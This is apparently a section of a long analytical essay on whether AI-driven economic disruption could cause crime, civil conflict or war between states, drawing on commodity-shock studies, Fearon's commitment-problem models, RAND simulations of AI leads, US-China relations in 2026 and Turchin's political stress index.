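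The earlier working paper by Dube and Vargas (2008) describes how this worked in practice. Paramilitary groups reportedly paid more than the official minimum wage. Some guerrillas received no salary, but the food and clothing they were given could be reason enough to join in hard times. In the oil regions, armed groups drilled so many holes in the main pipeline that people called it "the flute". The mayors of six oil towns gave one paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets.

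Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in the coffee areas, which counts against the explanation that farmers switched from coffee to coca and attracted armed groups. The pattern also held for other exports. Violence fell when sugar, banana, palm and tobacco prices rose, and increased when coal and gold prices rose. The size of the coffee effect is less certain than its direction, since the 2008 version estimated the increases in violence at only 4% to 8%.

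Researchers have since tested the idea in many more countries. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined evidence from 46 natural experiments. On average across all commodities, price changes had no effect on armed conflict. Higher prices for farm products reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil increased it, as they had in Colombia. Higher prices for gold and diamonds from small-scale mines also increased conflict slightly, even though this mining employs many people, who should have more to lose from fighting when prices rise. This is probably because rebels can easily carry the gold and diamonds away.

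In their draft, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020) reported that the estimated effect for farming fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant under a method meant to predict what would happen in places nobody had studied. The oil result didn't change. Some of the exceptions fit the theory. In one study, higher banana prices made conflict worse only where large plantations grew the fruit. Commercial mining had no clear effect, though that finding rests on only four estimates. A possible explanation is that a rebel group can't easily run a mine or carry off tons of ore.

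The meta-analysis left doubt about whether farm prices also affect whether full civil wars break out. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, traced the doubt to how an earlier study had measured prices. That study updated each country's mix of exports over time, so trouble before a war could change the measure even if world prices stayed the same. Ciccone instead held the mix fixed, using data for 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. With the mix fixed, a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices reduced the chance of a civil war starting by about 30%.

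### How far this applies to rich countries

None of this research shows that lower wages would start a civil war in a rich country. The countries in the meta-analysis were on average 40% as wealthy as the world at large and two thirds more prone to conflict, and Ciccone excluded rich countries. Colombia was already at war, and its armed groups were recruiting. An unemployed programmer in Ohio has no such group nearby to join, and would face police and courts that most of the countries studied could not afford.

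In rich countries, the same incentives seem more likely to affect crime. Dal Bó and Dal Bó cite an estimate that Americans lost more than 5% of national income a year to theft, fraud and similar crimes, and that the full burden of crime exceeded 15%. They also cite two American studies linking higher wages to less crime. One, by Eric Gould, Bruce Weinberg and David Mustard (2002), found that the wages of men without college degrees mattered more for the trend in crime from 1979 to 1997 than unemployment did. But hardship doesn't always raise crime. Property crime in the United States kept falling after the 2008 financial crisis, while unemployment doubled to 10%.

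Wealth from AI is also harder to seize than oil or diamonds. Chips are small and valuable enough to steal, but thieves need power, software and a data centre to do much with them. Most of the wealth consists of shares, contracts and software, which a militia can't tap like a pipeline, though criminals could take some of it through fraud and hacking. The larger prize would be control of a government that collected most of its revenue from AI companies. Theories of civil war predict that a richer state is more worth capturing, but Blair and colleagues found no general effect of this kind across commodities.

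The model's key assumption, that appropriation depends more on labour than the rest of the economy does, might also stop holding. Under that assumption, falling wages make it cheaper to recruit people. But if AI agents could run frauds and drones could guard property, neither criminals nor owners would need many recruits. Falling wages would then have less effect on crime, and the outcome would depend on whether thieves or owners had better machines.

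The evidence from Colombia applies best to poorer countries that have active armed groups and depend on exports that employ many people. If AI or robots replaced that work, wages would fall much as they did when coffee prices fell. The Philippines partly fits this description because it has a call-centre industry and long-running insurgencies. But most call-centre staff are educated workers in cities, while the insurgents recruit mainly in poor rural areas. Job losses would probably affect recruitment by reducing the money that these workers send home, so the effect would be weaker than in a Colombian village, where the coffee growers themselves could join an armed group.

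## Whether shifts in power between states lead to war

Low wages can help an armed group find recruits, but they don't explain why one government attacks another. The more common worry about war is that AI could change the balance of power so quickly that a government would rather fight now than face a much stronger rival later. That could happen even while both countries were getting richer.

### Why states fight when a deal would suit both

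War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states are equally likely to win a disputed territory, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. Each can expect war to leave it with 40% of that value on average, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40%. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why states fight anyway. Governments exaggerate or hide their strength and resolve to get better terms, so each can misjudge what the other would accept. They can also face a commitment problem, because no court or police force can make a state keep a deal that it later wants to break.

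A two-period example shows how a commitment problem can lead to war. Two states dispute something worth one unit in each period. They can fight once, and the winner keeps everything from then on. One state is in decline, so its chance of winning falls from p in the first period to q in the second.

Fighting today brings the declining state 2p on average, minus its own war costs. If it waits, it can get at most the whole stake today. Next period it can get at most q plus the rising state's war costs, because the rising state would fight rather than concede more. With C as the two sides' combined war costs, no peaceful offer can match fighting today if

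2p − q − 1 > C

Suppose the declining state has a 0.8 chance of winning a war today. If its chance falls to 0.2 next period, it attacks whenever the two states' combined war costs are below 0.4 of one period's stake. If its chance falls only to 0.6, that threshold is zero, so peace is always possible.

Even in the first case, both states would do better than by fighting if the rising state handed over the whole stake today and promised the declining state 60% of it next period. But by then the rising state would have an 80% chance of winning a war, so it would have no reason to keep the promise. The declining state knows this, and the most the rising state can give it in advance is today's stake.

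Growth makes this problem worse. The table shows the combined war costs needed to keep the peace, as a multiple of today's stake, when the declining state's chance of winning today is 0.8:

| Its chance next period | Stake stays the same | Stake grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.8 |

After tenfold growth, a fifth of the new stake is worth twice the whole of the old one. The declining state may still attack, because winning now would bring it most of the much larger stake. This limits Drexler's argument that abundance makes grabbing pointless. As in his calculation, peace is easier to keep if war would wreck the new economy or if leaders soon lose interest in extra wealth, but neither condition is included in the table.

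Other assumptions also change the result. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides, assumes the rising state makes every demand, so it keeps all the savings from avoiding a war in the second period. Peace then fails if the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles, unless war is very costly. The length of time the winner keeps the stake also matters. With three periods, a single fall in the declining state's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6 would be enough to cause war if the combined costs of war were below 0.2.

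In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately, including preventive wars and wars over territory that would strengthen whoever held it, such as the Golan Heights. He also described a different route to war, in which a state attacks because deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat. An expensive AI arms race could create that incentive even if neither side was gaining an advantage.

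An attack by a declining state of this kind is a form of desperate competition, even if its people are not poor.

### First strikes and hidden strength

An advantage to attacking first can also make peace unstable. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. No peaceful division can hold if attacking, rather than waiting to be attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war as a share of the stake. For example, if a state has a 70% chance of winning when it attacks and a 40% chance when it defends, the 30-point difference exceeds combined costs of 20% of the stake, so neither side could safely leave the other alone.

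AI might widen that difference, for instance by helping an attacker disable an enemy's communications before it can respond. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, uses Fearon's two explanations to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

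AI is also easier to hide than an army. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence, but as Fearon points out, they could not explain how they planned to win without making victory less likely. A government with a secret way into its rival's computer networks would have the same problem, because the rival would block it as soon as it found out.

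### How large an AI lead could become

The commitment problem is serious only if AI would change the balance of power quickly. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from RAND, models two rival blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader starts with better AI, wider use of it and more hardware. Better AI spreads further through its economy, wider use helps its developers improve the technology, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies and invests. Once the initial head start has faded, the technology gap changes each year by

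λ × (technology gap) + β × (gap in AI use)

Copying tends to close the gap if λ is negative, but if λ is positive, the leader's better AI helps it build still better AI, so the gap grows faster as it widens. The parameter β measures how much developers learn from wider use.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts lasting between 3 and 24 months. The conditions for convergence held and the blocs moved back towards parity in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment responded. In 39% to 62%, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower, which requires its economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for two decades. In the remaining runs the gap was widening, but by year 20 the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

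These percentages depend on the values chosen for λ, so they are not probabilities that such a gap will occur. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about five runs in eight assumed a self-reinforcing lead from the start. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. By a rough calculation, almost four in five of them ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in 18 of the others. Whether a small lead becomes overwhelming therefore depends mostly on whether AI can speed up its own improvement faster than rivals can copy it, which the simulations assume rather than test.

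Several other assumptions in the model favour a large gap: AI can do all human work, its owners never lose control of it, and copying gets no easier as the leader pulls away. Sytsma acknowledges that without the last assumption, the gap could become very large but stop short of growing forever. There has also been a good deal of copying in recent years. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023.

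Sytsma also examined what a follower could do after the leader had become five times richer. The strongest option combined tight restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without a self-reinforcing lead, but in only about 12% of cases with one. Acting earlier worked better, particularly against a self-reinforcing lead. A follower that feared this kind of lead would therefore want to act before it could tell whether the lead was self-reinforcing, and the leader might see those actions as an attack.

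### Sabotage as a deterrent

A government that feared being left behind could try to slow its rival's AI project without going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this threat could keep the peace. A state that built and controlled a superintelligence could dominate the others, and one that lost control of it could endanger everybody. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage any project that looks close to success, and knowing this should deter every state from trying for dominance.

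They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to avoid panic.

If sabotaging a rival's AI projects worked, it would slow the shift in power that makes a declining state want to fight. But if sabotage is easy, states will also be more tempted to try it. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company training a better model is working on a commercial product or a weapon, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A state considering sabotage would have to guess which it was, and the victim would have to decide whether to retaliate.

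Attacks on a rival's programme can also backfire. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop Saddam Hussein from building nuclear weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme where it had none before, though the new programme took a slower technical route. An AI project that continued in secret would be harder for rivals to watch, so they would have more reason to fear the worst.

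### Nuclear weapons and the speed of the race

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to think a state could fall far behind in AI without having to fight. In the two-period example, they make the losses from war far larger than anything a state could hope to win. Fearon made this case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. Before nuclear weapons, a country so much weaker than its enemies would have needed a powerful ally.

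Fearon considers the two ways AGI might end this protection. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, but it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores, and thousands of steps would all have to work with no chance to rehearse them. The attacker could instead build a perfect missile defence, but the rival could still smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities or send them by sea. Decoys would make both tasks harder. He concedes that states might race to restore their deterrents if AGI weakened them, and that this race would itself be dangerous.

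Fearon's argument applies better to conquest than to lesser disputes. He compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A state that cares more about the prize can outbid a stronger one. A country falling behind in AI could therefore feel safe from invasion and still fear losing a dispute over a place like Taiwan. Fearon thinks AI could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed rival does not consider vital, although he expects better targeting to favour defenders on the whole.

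Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as what it can do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in the same collection that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, even if its information was incomplete. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before people can intervene. He expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and he thinks competition at this speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety.

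Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues instead that faster AI development could make war less likely. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years and considers the uncertain period before it the most dangerous, because states will be guessing at one another's capabilities. A faster and more open race would shorten that period, she argues, and AGI could then help governments predict how a rival would react in a crisis.

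Openness would reduce the kind of misjudgement that Russia made in 1904, but it wouldn't solve a commitment problem. In the two-period example, both states know everything about each other, and the declining one attacks because it can foresee the consequences of its decline. Kreps's proposal would help prevent wars that begin in error, but a fast shift in power could make a deliberate preventive attack more attractive. Fearon's argument is more reassuring about that danger, because it implies that the weaker state has a reason to believe it will survive.

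### Whether an automated economy is worth conquering

Attacking also makes more sense if the winner can profit from what it captures. Peter Liberman, in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), studied foreign rule over industrial economies, including western Europe under Nazi Germany, the Ruhr under France and Belgium, and eastern Europe under the Soviet Union. He found that a ruthless occupier could take a great deal, because people who depend on wages can't refuse to work for long, and modern records and police make a country easier to exploit. Germany took more than a third of French output in some years of the Second World War. But the profits could fade, and the Soviet Union ended up subsidising parts of its empire.

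Stephen Brooks objected in *Producing Security* (2005) that modern production is harder to seize, because companies spread it across many countries and it relies on skilled people who can leave. In *Productive Pacifists* (2020), Jonathan Markowitz, Suzie Mulesky, Benjamin Graham and Christopher Fariss argue that a state living on income from land has much to gain from taking more of it, while one that lives by producing goods and services gains more from investing at home. Their evidence links the spread of production-based economies to the decline of conquest for profit.

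Automation could reverse that change in two ways. If machines made labour and expertise plentiful, a larger share of national income would come from whatever remained scarce, such as mineral deposits, energy sites and land. Economies that now depend on production would come to resemble the land-based ones that fought over territory. A conqueror with its own robots would also need less cooperation from the people it conquered, so strikes and emigration would do it less harm.

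But the most valuable parts of an AI economy would be hard to capture intact. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, could remotely disable those in Taiwan if China invaded. Software can be erased or copied elsewhere, and a state can steal a model without occupying a country. Minerals are easier to seize, but a rich state can usually buy them for much less than a war would cost. The finding about production is therefore most likely to reverse if states also stop trusting one another to sell.

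Poor countries with minerals are the most exposed to war. In 2024 the rebel group M23 captured Rubaya, a mining area in eastern Congo that supplies about 15% of the world's coltan, an ore used in electronics. UN experts say that neighbouring Rwanda supports the group. A wealthy state that buys the ore from whoever controls the mine does not need to fight such wars itself.

### Empires in an age of growth

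In the late nineteenth century, countries richer than any before them conquered much of the world. European states controlled roughly a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and about nine tenths by 1914. Daniel Headrick, in *The Tools of Empire* (1981), attributed much of this speed to steamboats, quinine and modern guns, which had made conquest easier. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British and Egyptian forces killed more than 10,000 people and lost about 50.

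Rivalry played a large part in the European conquest of Africa, and governments often claimed land to stop another power from taking it first. Europeans did not conquer Africa because they were running out of food or work. It is also doubtful that the conquering countries as a whole profited. Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback calculated in *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986) that British taxpayers bore much of the cost of defending the empire, while the gains went to a fairly small group of investors.

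The imperial powers mostly avoided fighting one another over Africa. They agreed on rules for claiming territory at the Berlin conference of 1884–85, and when French and British troops met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, France backed down. This is the most worrying precedent for countries without advanced AI or nuclear weapons, because it shows that leading powers can grow and stay at peace with one another while using violence against weaker societies. Today's weaker states are better protected in some ways, because their people can get modern weapons and occupying a hostile population has proved very expensive since 1945. Cheap surveillance and drones could erode that protection.

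### Germany's fears in 1914

Germany in 1914 is the best-known case of a state that may have attacked because it expected to decline. Russia was expanding its army and building railways towards its western border, and German generals thought that by 1917 they would no longer be able to win. In the spring of 1914 the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to prepare for a preventive war while Germany still had a chance. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland explains the war mainly by this fear of decline.

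Germany's industry had overtaken Britain's in several fields, and Europe's economies were growing and trading heavily with one another, so Germany was not economically desperate. The case therefore supports the two-period example's point that prosperity does not remove the fear of a shift in power.

Governments also misread one another. Fearon describes how Jagow dismissed Russian threats in advance, writing on 18 July that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders knew he would have said so even if he were bluffing. Germany hid how strongly it was backing Austria, so the British may not have seen the need for a firm warning until 29 July. Historians still disagree about how much each cause contributed. Better information might have kept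 the peace if German leaders expected Russia and Britain to stay out, but it would not have done so for long if they wanted war before 1917.

### Power shifts that stayed peaceful

Many large shifts in power have not led to war. The United States overtook Britain as the world's largest economy in the late nineteenth century. Britain could have resisted, but it accepted arbitration when the Americans intervened in its border dispute with Venezuela in 1895, and in 1901 it gave up its right to share control of a canal across Central America. Britain was more worried about rivals closer to home and did not expect the Americans to threaten its survival.

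A harder test came between 1945 and 1949, when the United States had the only atomic bombs and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build its own. As Hendrycks and colleagues recount, even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. A war with the Soviet Union would have been long and destructive, because the first American bombs were few and the Soviet army was large. The Soviet Union also did not attack the West when it lost its empire and broke apart between 1989 and 1991.

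Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) counts 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. Historians have disputed his choice of cases, so the ratio is a poor estimate of the risk. Neither of his cases from after 1945 led to war, which fits the idea that nuclear weapons have made preventive attacks much less attractive. But none of the 16 involved growth close to that in Sytsma's most extreme simulations. The United States passed Britain over decades, which gave the two countries time to settle their disputes one by one.

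### Rising and slowing powers

Preventive-war theory expects the declining state to attack, but rising states sometimes start wars too. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) gives the examples of Germany and Japan, which were weak but rising before the Second World War. Under Fearon's and Powell's models, both should have waited until they were stronger. Monteiro and Debs instead ask when a weak state would expect its situation to get worse. Japan had reason to expect this in the summer of 1941, when the United States, which provided about four fifths of its oil, cut off the supply.

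Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts, thinks the most dangerous moment comes when a fast-growing power slows down. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), he examined great powers whose long booms ended and found that they tended to become more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad. He argues this happens because rapid growth raises people's expectations and the government's ambitions, and a slowdown then makes leaders worry about unrest and lost opportunities. After the panic of 1893, the United States built up its navy, went to war with Spain and took the Philippines. Russia expanded into Manchuria after its 1890s boom faded.

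Beckley applies this to China, whose property market began to slump in 2021 and whose working-age population is shrinking. At market exchange rates, China's economy fell from about three quarters the size of America's in 2021 to less than two thirds in 2024, partly because of a strong dollar and American inflation. The theory links economic disruption to war more directly than the commitment problem does, because it includes leaders' fear of their own people.

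It is also less certain, because great powers are few, each slowdown coincided with other events, and researchers have some freedom in deciding what counts as aggression. Japan's growth slowed sharply in the 1970s and nearly stopped in the 1990s, yet it attacked nobody. It was a democracy with an American security guarantee, so the effect of a slowdown may depend on a country's politics and alliances. If Beckley is right, AI could make China less dangerous by reviving its growth, or more dangerous if job losses came first or the gains went mainly to American companies.

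### China and the United States in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, partly to keep its lead. A Chinese government that expected this lead to become permanent would have the incentives of the declining state in the two-period example. It would also partly resemble Japan in 1941, because a stronger rival would be limiting its growth. But Japan's navy could not operate without oil, whereas China makes its own chips, trains competitive models on domestic and foreign chips, and has a nuclear deterrent.

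China can also retaliate, because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of them, and within weeks a shortage of magnets forced Ford to halt production at a Chicago plant. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

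The United States has since loosened its chip policy. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (August 2026) that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no data-centre revenue from China.

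This mutual dependence gives both governments a reason to avoid war as long as they expect it to last. Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade makes war less likely when leaders expect it to continue, and more likely when they expect a rival to cut them off. Each country is now building its own supply of what the other controls. In the long run, that would make threats to cut off supplies less serious, but a war would also disrupt their economies less.

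Taiwan connects these problems because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory. An invasion would probably stop production. This would hurt China too, though less than its rivals if it already could not buy the best chips. But China's claim is much older than the AI industry, and Chinese leaders also have to consider a possible war with the United States.

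The United States and China have made some progress in talks on AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026).

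A channel for the two governments to discuss incidents could help prevent a war that begins with a misunderstanding, such as one over a cyberattack by an AI agent that neither government ordered. But it would not bind a state that later became much stronger. That would require limits on how fast either country could pull ahead, and a way to check that both were complying.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that such checks are difficult because civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military systems recognisable. Brundage is more hopeful about monitoring the largest projects, because governments could track the huge numbers of chips these projects need, which come from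 a few manufacturers. He notes that negotiating earlier arms control agreements and developing ways to verify them took years, so a shift in power that took only a few years could be over before inspectors were ready.

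## When unemployment, unrest and state failure arrive together

For the whole scenario to happen, people must lose work, unrest must rise, the state must weaken and desperate competition must follow, all within a few years. If each step had a 50% chance and did not affect the others, all four would happen about 6% of the time:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

If the steps always happened together, the chance of all of them happening would be 50%. So two people could agree on how likely each step is and still give estimates of the overall danger that differ by a factor of eight.

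A shared cause can put the answer anywhere between those figures. Suppose the transition is equally likely to be fast or slow, and every step is more likely if it is fast. In each row of this invented example, the overall chance of each step is still 50%:

| Chance of each step if fast | Chance of each step if slow | Chance of all four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 75% | 25% | 16% |
| 90% | 10% | 33% |
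| 100% | 0% | 50% |

One step can also cause the next, as when lost wages lead to riots. If riots are what threatens the state, a government can protect it by using income support to prevent them. But preventing riots is not enough if the speed of the disruption threatens the state directly, by overwhelming its courts and tax offices.

Some steps make others less likely. Chinese police bought more facial recognition after local unrest, and the technology then helped them prevent further unrest. If governments usually responded like this, the state might weaken in only 20% of the cases with both job losses and unrest, and the chance of all four steps would fall to 2.5%. The fast growth from machines that displace workers can also enlarge the tax base.

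### An index of political stress

The sociologist Jack Goldstone began developing *structural-demographic theory* in the 1980s to explain why England and several Asian states broke down in the seventeenth century. He recalls finding that population growth could impoverish ordinary people, produce too many would-be members of the elite and drain the state's finances, all at once. Peter Turchin, a former population ecologist, later adapted the theory to the modern United States.

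In the theory, plentiful labour lowers wages and enriches employers. More families can then afford to seek high office or a prestigious career, but the number of such positions hardly grows. Some of those who miss out turn against the system and lead the discontented poor. Turchin and Korotayev compare the process to an earthquake in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (2020). Researchers can measure the slow build-up of pressure, but they probably can't predict the event that releases it.

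Turchin and Korotayev multiply three pressures into one index:

stress = hardship × elite rivalry × fiscal distress

Each part combines several measures:

- Hardship = (1/w) × (share of people living in cities) × (share aged 20 to 29). Here w is the typical wage divided by national income per person. Turchin (2013) includes young adults because a large generation entering work tends to depress its own wages, and because people in their twenties are easier to radicalise.
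- Elite rivalry = (1/ε) × (e/s). Here ε is average elite income divided by national income per person, e is the elite's share of the population, and s is the number of government jobs per person.
- Fiscal distress = (public debt / national income) × (1 − T), where T is the share of people who trust the government.

The index multiplies hardship, elite rivalry and fiscal distress, so doubling all three raises it eightfold. If they were added, it would only double. Multiplying them builds in the assumption that the pressures are much more dangerous in combination, so a high score can't be evidence that they are. It also lets one healthy part make up for the others. If fiscal distress fell to a tenth of its level, hardship and elite rivalry could both triple and the index would still be lower than before.

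A rapid transition to AI could add to hardship by lowering wages and, at the same time, leave graduates competing for fewer good positions. Governments might also borrow to replace lost taxes on wages. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Turchin expects generative AI to cause a huge destabilising shock lasting perhaps a decade, until people learn to work with the machines. He thinks a government could manage the shock because it can foresee the graduates' frustration, but he has no confidence that the polarised American political system would.

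Lawyers are Turchin's main example. The French blogger perrick (2023), in a note also titled *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, quotes Turchin citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. Guardians of Democracy's *The Scholar Who Predicted America's Breakdown Says It's Just Beginning* (2025) reports that Turchin said that year that AI's disruption of professions like law, along with cuts in government jobs, was already intensifying competition within the elite. The decline in junior hiring partly fits his account. But many of the young people affected wanted an ordinary office job, and it isn't obvious that losing one makes somebody a rival for power.

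### How good the forecasts are

In 2010 Turchin predicted in the journal Nature that instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. The forecast went against the trend, since protests and riots had been declining for 25 to 40 years in the countries he later checked. Turchin and Korotayev found that anti-government demonstrations and riots each became about ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and that Britain followed the same pattern. In the Noema essay *Welcome To The ‘Turbulent Twenties’*, Goldstone and Turchin present the rising index as a warning of trouble into the 2020s.

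The forecast got the direction right, but this only modestly supports a theory of revolutions and civil wars. No western European state broke down, and in the United States after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots, whereas riots had dominated the peak in the 1960s. People may demonstrate because they still expect the government to listen.

The timing also raises doubts about the cause. Earlier unrest in France, Italy and Spain peaked at different times, yet protests rose in all three after 2010, much as they did in Britain and America. Pressures that build over decades within each country would not obviously make protests rise everywhere at once. A shared shock would explain this more easily, and the 2008 financial crisis and the spread of smartphones are both candidates. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that connected countries are not independent tests.

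A more serious weakness is that almost all the earlier studies Turchin and Korotayev list are of crises, from the fall of the Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. To find out whether a high index leads to breakdown, researchers would also need to study many countries that scored high but stayed calm. One useful exception on the list is Britain during the Chartist protests of the 1830s and 1840s, which came close to breakdown but avoided it. Turchin and Korotayev concede that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he had built the theory from some of the same data, but they argue that later studies used new cases.

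The measures have problems too. A government may have a large public debt because it is in trouble or because lenders trust it. Britain owed about twice its national income after the Napoleonic Wars, and Japan owes more than twice its national income today. It is even harder to say who belongs to the elite. In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, Mounk argues that it is conceptually confused and empirically false to explain American instability by a surplus of elites.

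*Political Stress Index of Poland* (Stachowiak and Pasek, 2025) tests Turchin's version of the index on another country. The index rises sharply between 1970 and 1990 and peaks as communism falls. The rise comes from debt, which grew tenfold, and elite rivalry, which grew almost 200-fold, while calculated hardship hardly changed. But the equations put 93% of Poles in the elite, although a workers' movement, Solidarity, led the opposition to the regime. Stachowiak and Pasek suggest that the "elite" number may actually measure resentment over pay that had built up for years.

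The absurd number comes from the equation for the size of the elite. When wages are low, employers keep more of what workers produce, and the theory assumes that more people then rise into the elite:

yearly change in e = μ × (w₀ − w) / w

Here w₀ is the wage at which as many people enter the elite as leave it, and μ sets how strongly the elite's size responds to wages. Stachowiak and Pasek point out that Turchin used two values of μ, 0.1 and 0.002, with little explanation. Suppose 10% of people belong to the elite and wages fall to half of w₀. After five years, the elite would make up 60% of the population with the larger value and 11% with the smaller. In the model, a larger elite also has to share its income among more people, so rivalry rises with the square of e. Rivalry would therefore grow 36-fold with the larger value and by about a fifth with the smaller.

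An index this sensitive can't show how dangerous an AI shock would be. The equation also fits AI poorly because it assumes that the elite gains whatever workers lose. AI could shift income from lawyers and analysts, as well as clerks, to a small number of shareholders.

Emigration may also relieve the pressure the theory describes. Poland had another large generation of people in their twenties around 2006, but no revolt followed. Stachowiak and Pasek attribute this to the many who left for work elsewhere in Europe after Poland joined the European Union. Emigration would provide less relief if AI reduced the demand for young workers in many countries at once.

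### What happened when the Soviet Union fell

The former Soviet republics came close to the full sequence of economic disruption, unrest and state failure in the 1990s, though no new technology caused it. Russia's official output fell by about 40% between 1990 and 1998, and Ukraine's fell by more than half. These figures overstate the loss, because much business moved off the books and some Soviet output had been goods nobody wanted. The rise in deaths is harder to discount, with life expectancy for Russian men dropping from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994.

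Researchers disagree about how many of those deaths the economic collapse caused. *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2009), by David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee, linked rapid mass privatisation to a rise of about 13% in the death rate of working-age men. Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller (2013) attributed much of Russia's surge in deaths to the end of Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, which had kept heavy drinkers alive for a few more years. Both explanations could be partly right, since people who lose their work and savings may drink more.

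The Russian state weakened in the 1990s. By 1998 federal revenue had fallen to roughly a tenth of national income, public employees and pensioners had waited months to be paid, and in August the government defaulted on its domestic debt. The murder rate more than doubled between 1990 and 1994. Vadim Volkov's *Violent Entrepreneurs* (2002) describes how gangs and private security firms took over protecting businesses and enforcing contracts, much as Samuel Hammond fears private groups would in an AI economy.

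Yet most Russians did not riot in the 1990s. In *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (2003), Debra Javeline studied workers whose employers had stopped paying them. Managers and the government blamed each other, and many workers could not decide who was responsible. Those who blamed somebody specific were more likely to protest. Deadly conflicts broke out in Chechnya, Georgia, Moldova and Tajikistan, and between Armenia and Azerbaijan, but these were mainly over who would rule a territory. Ukraine had one of the deepest slumps but stayed peaceful that decade.

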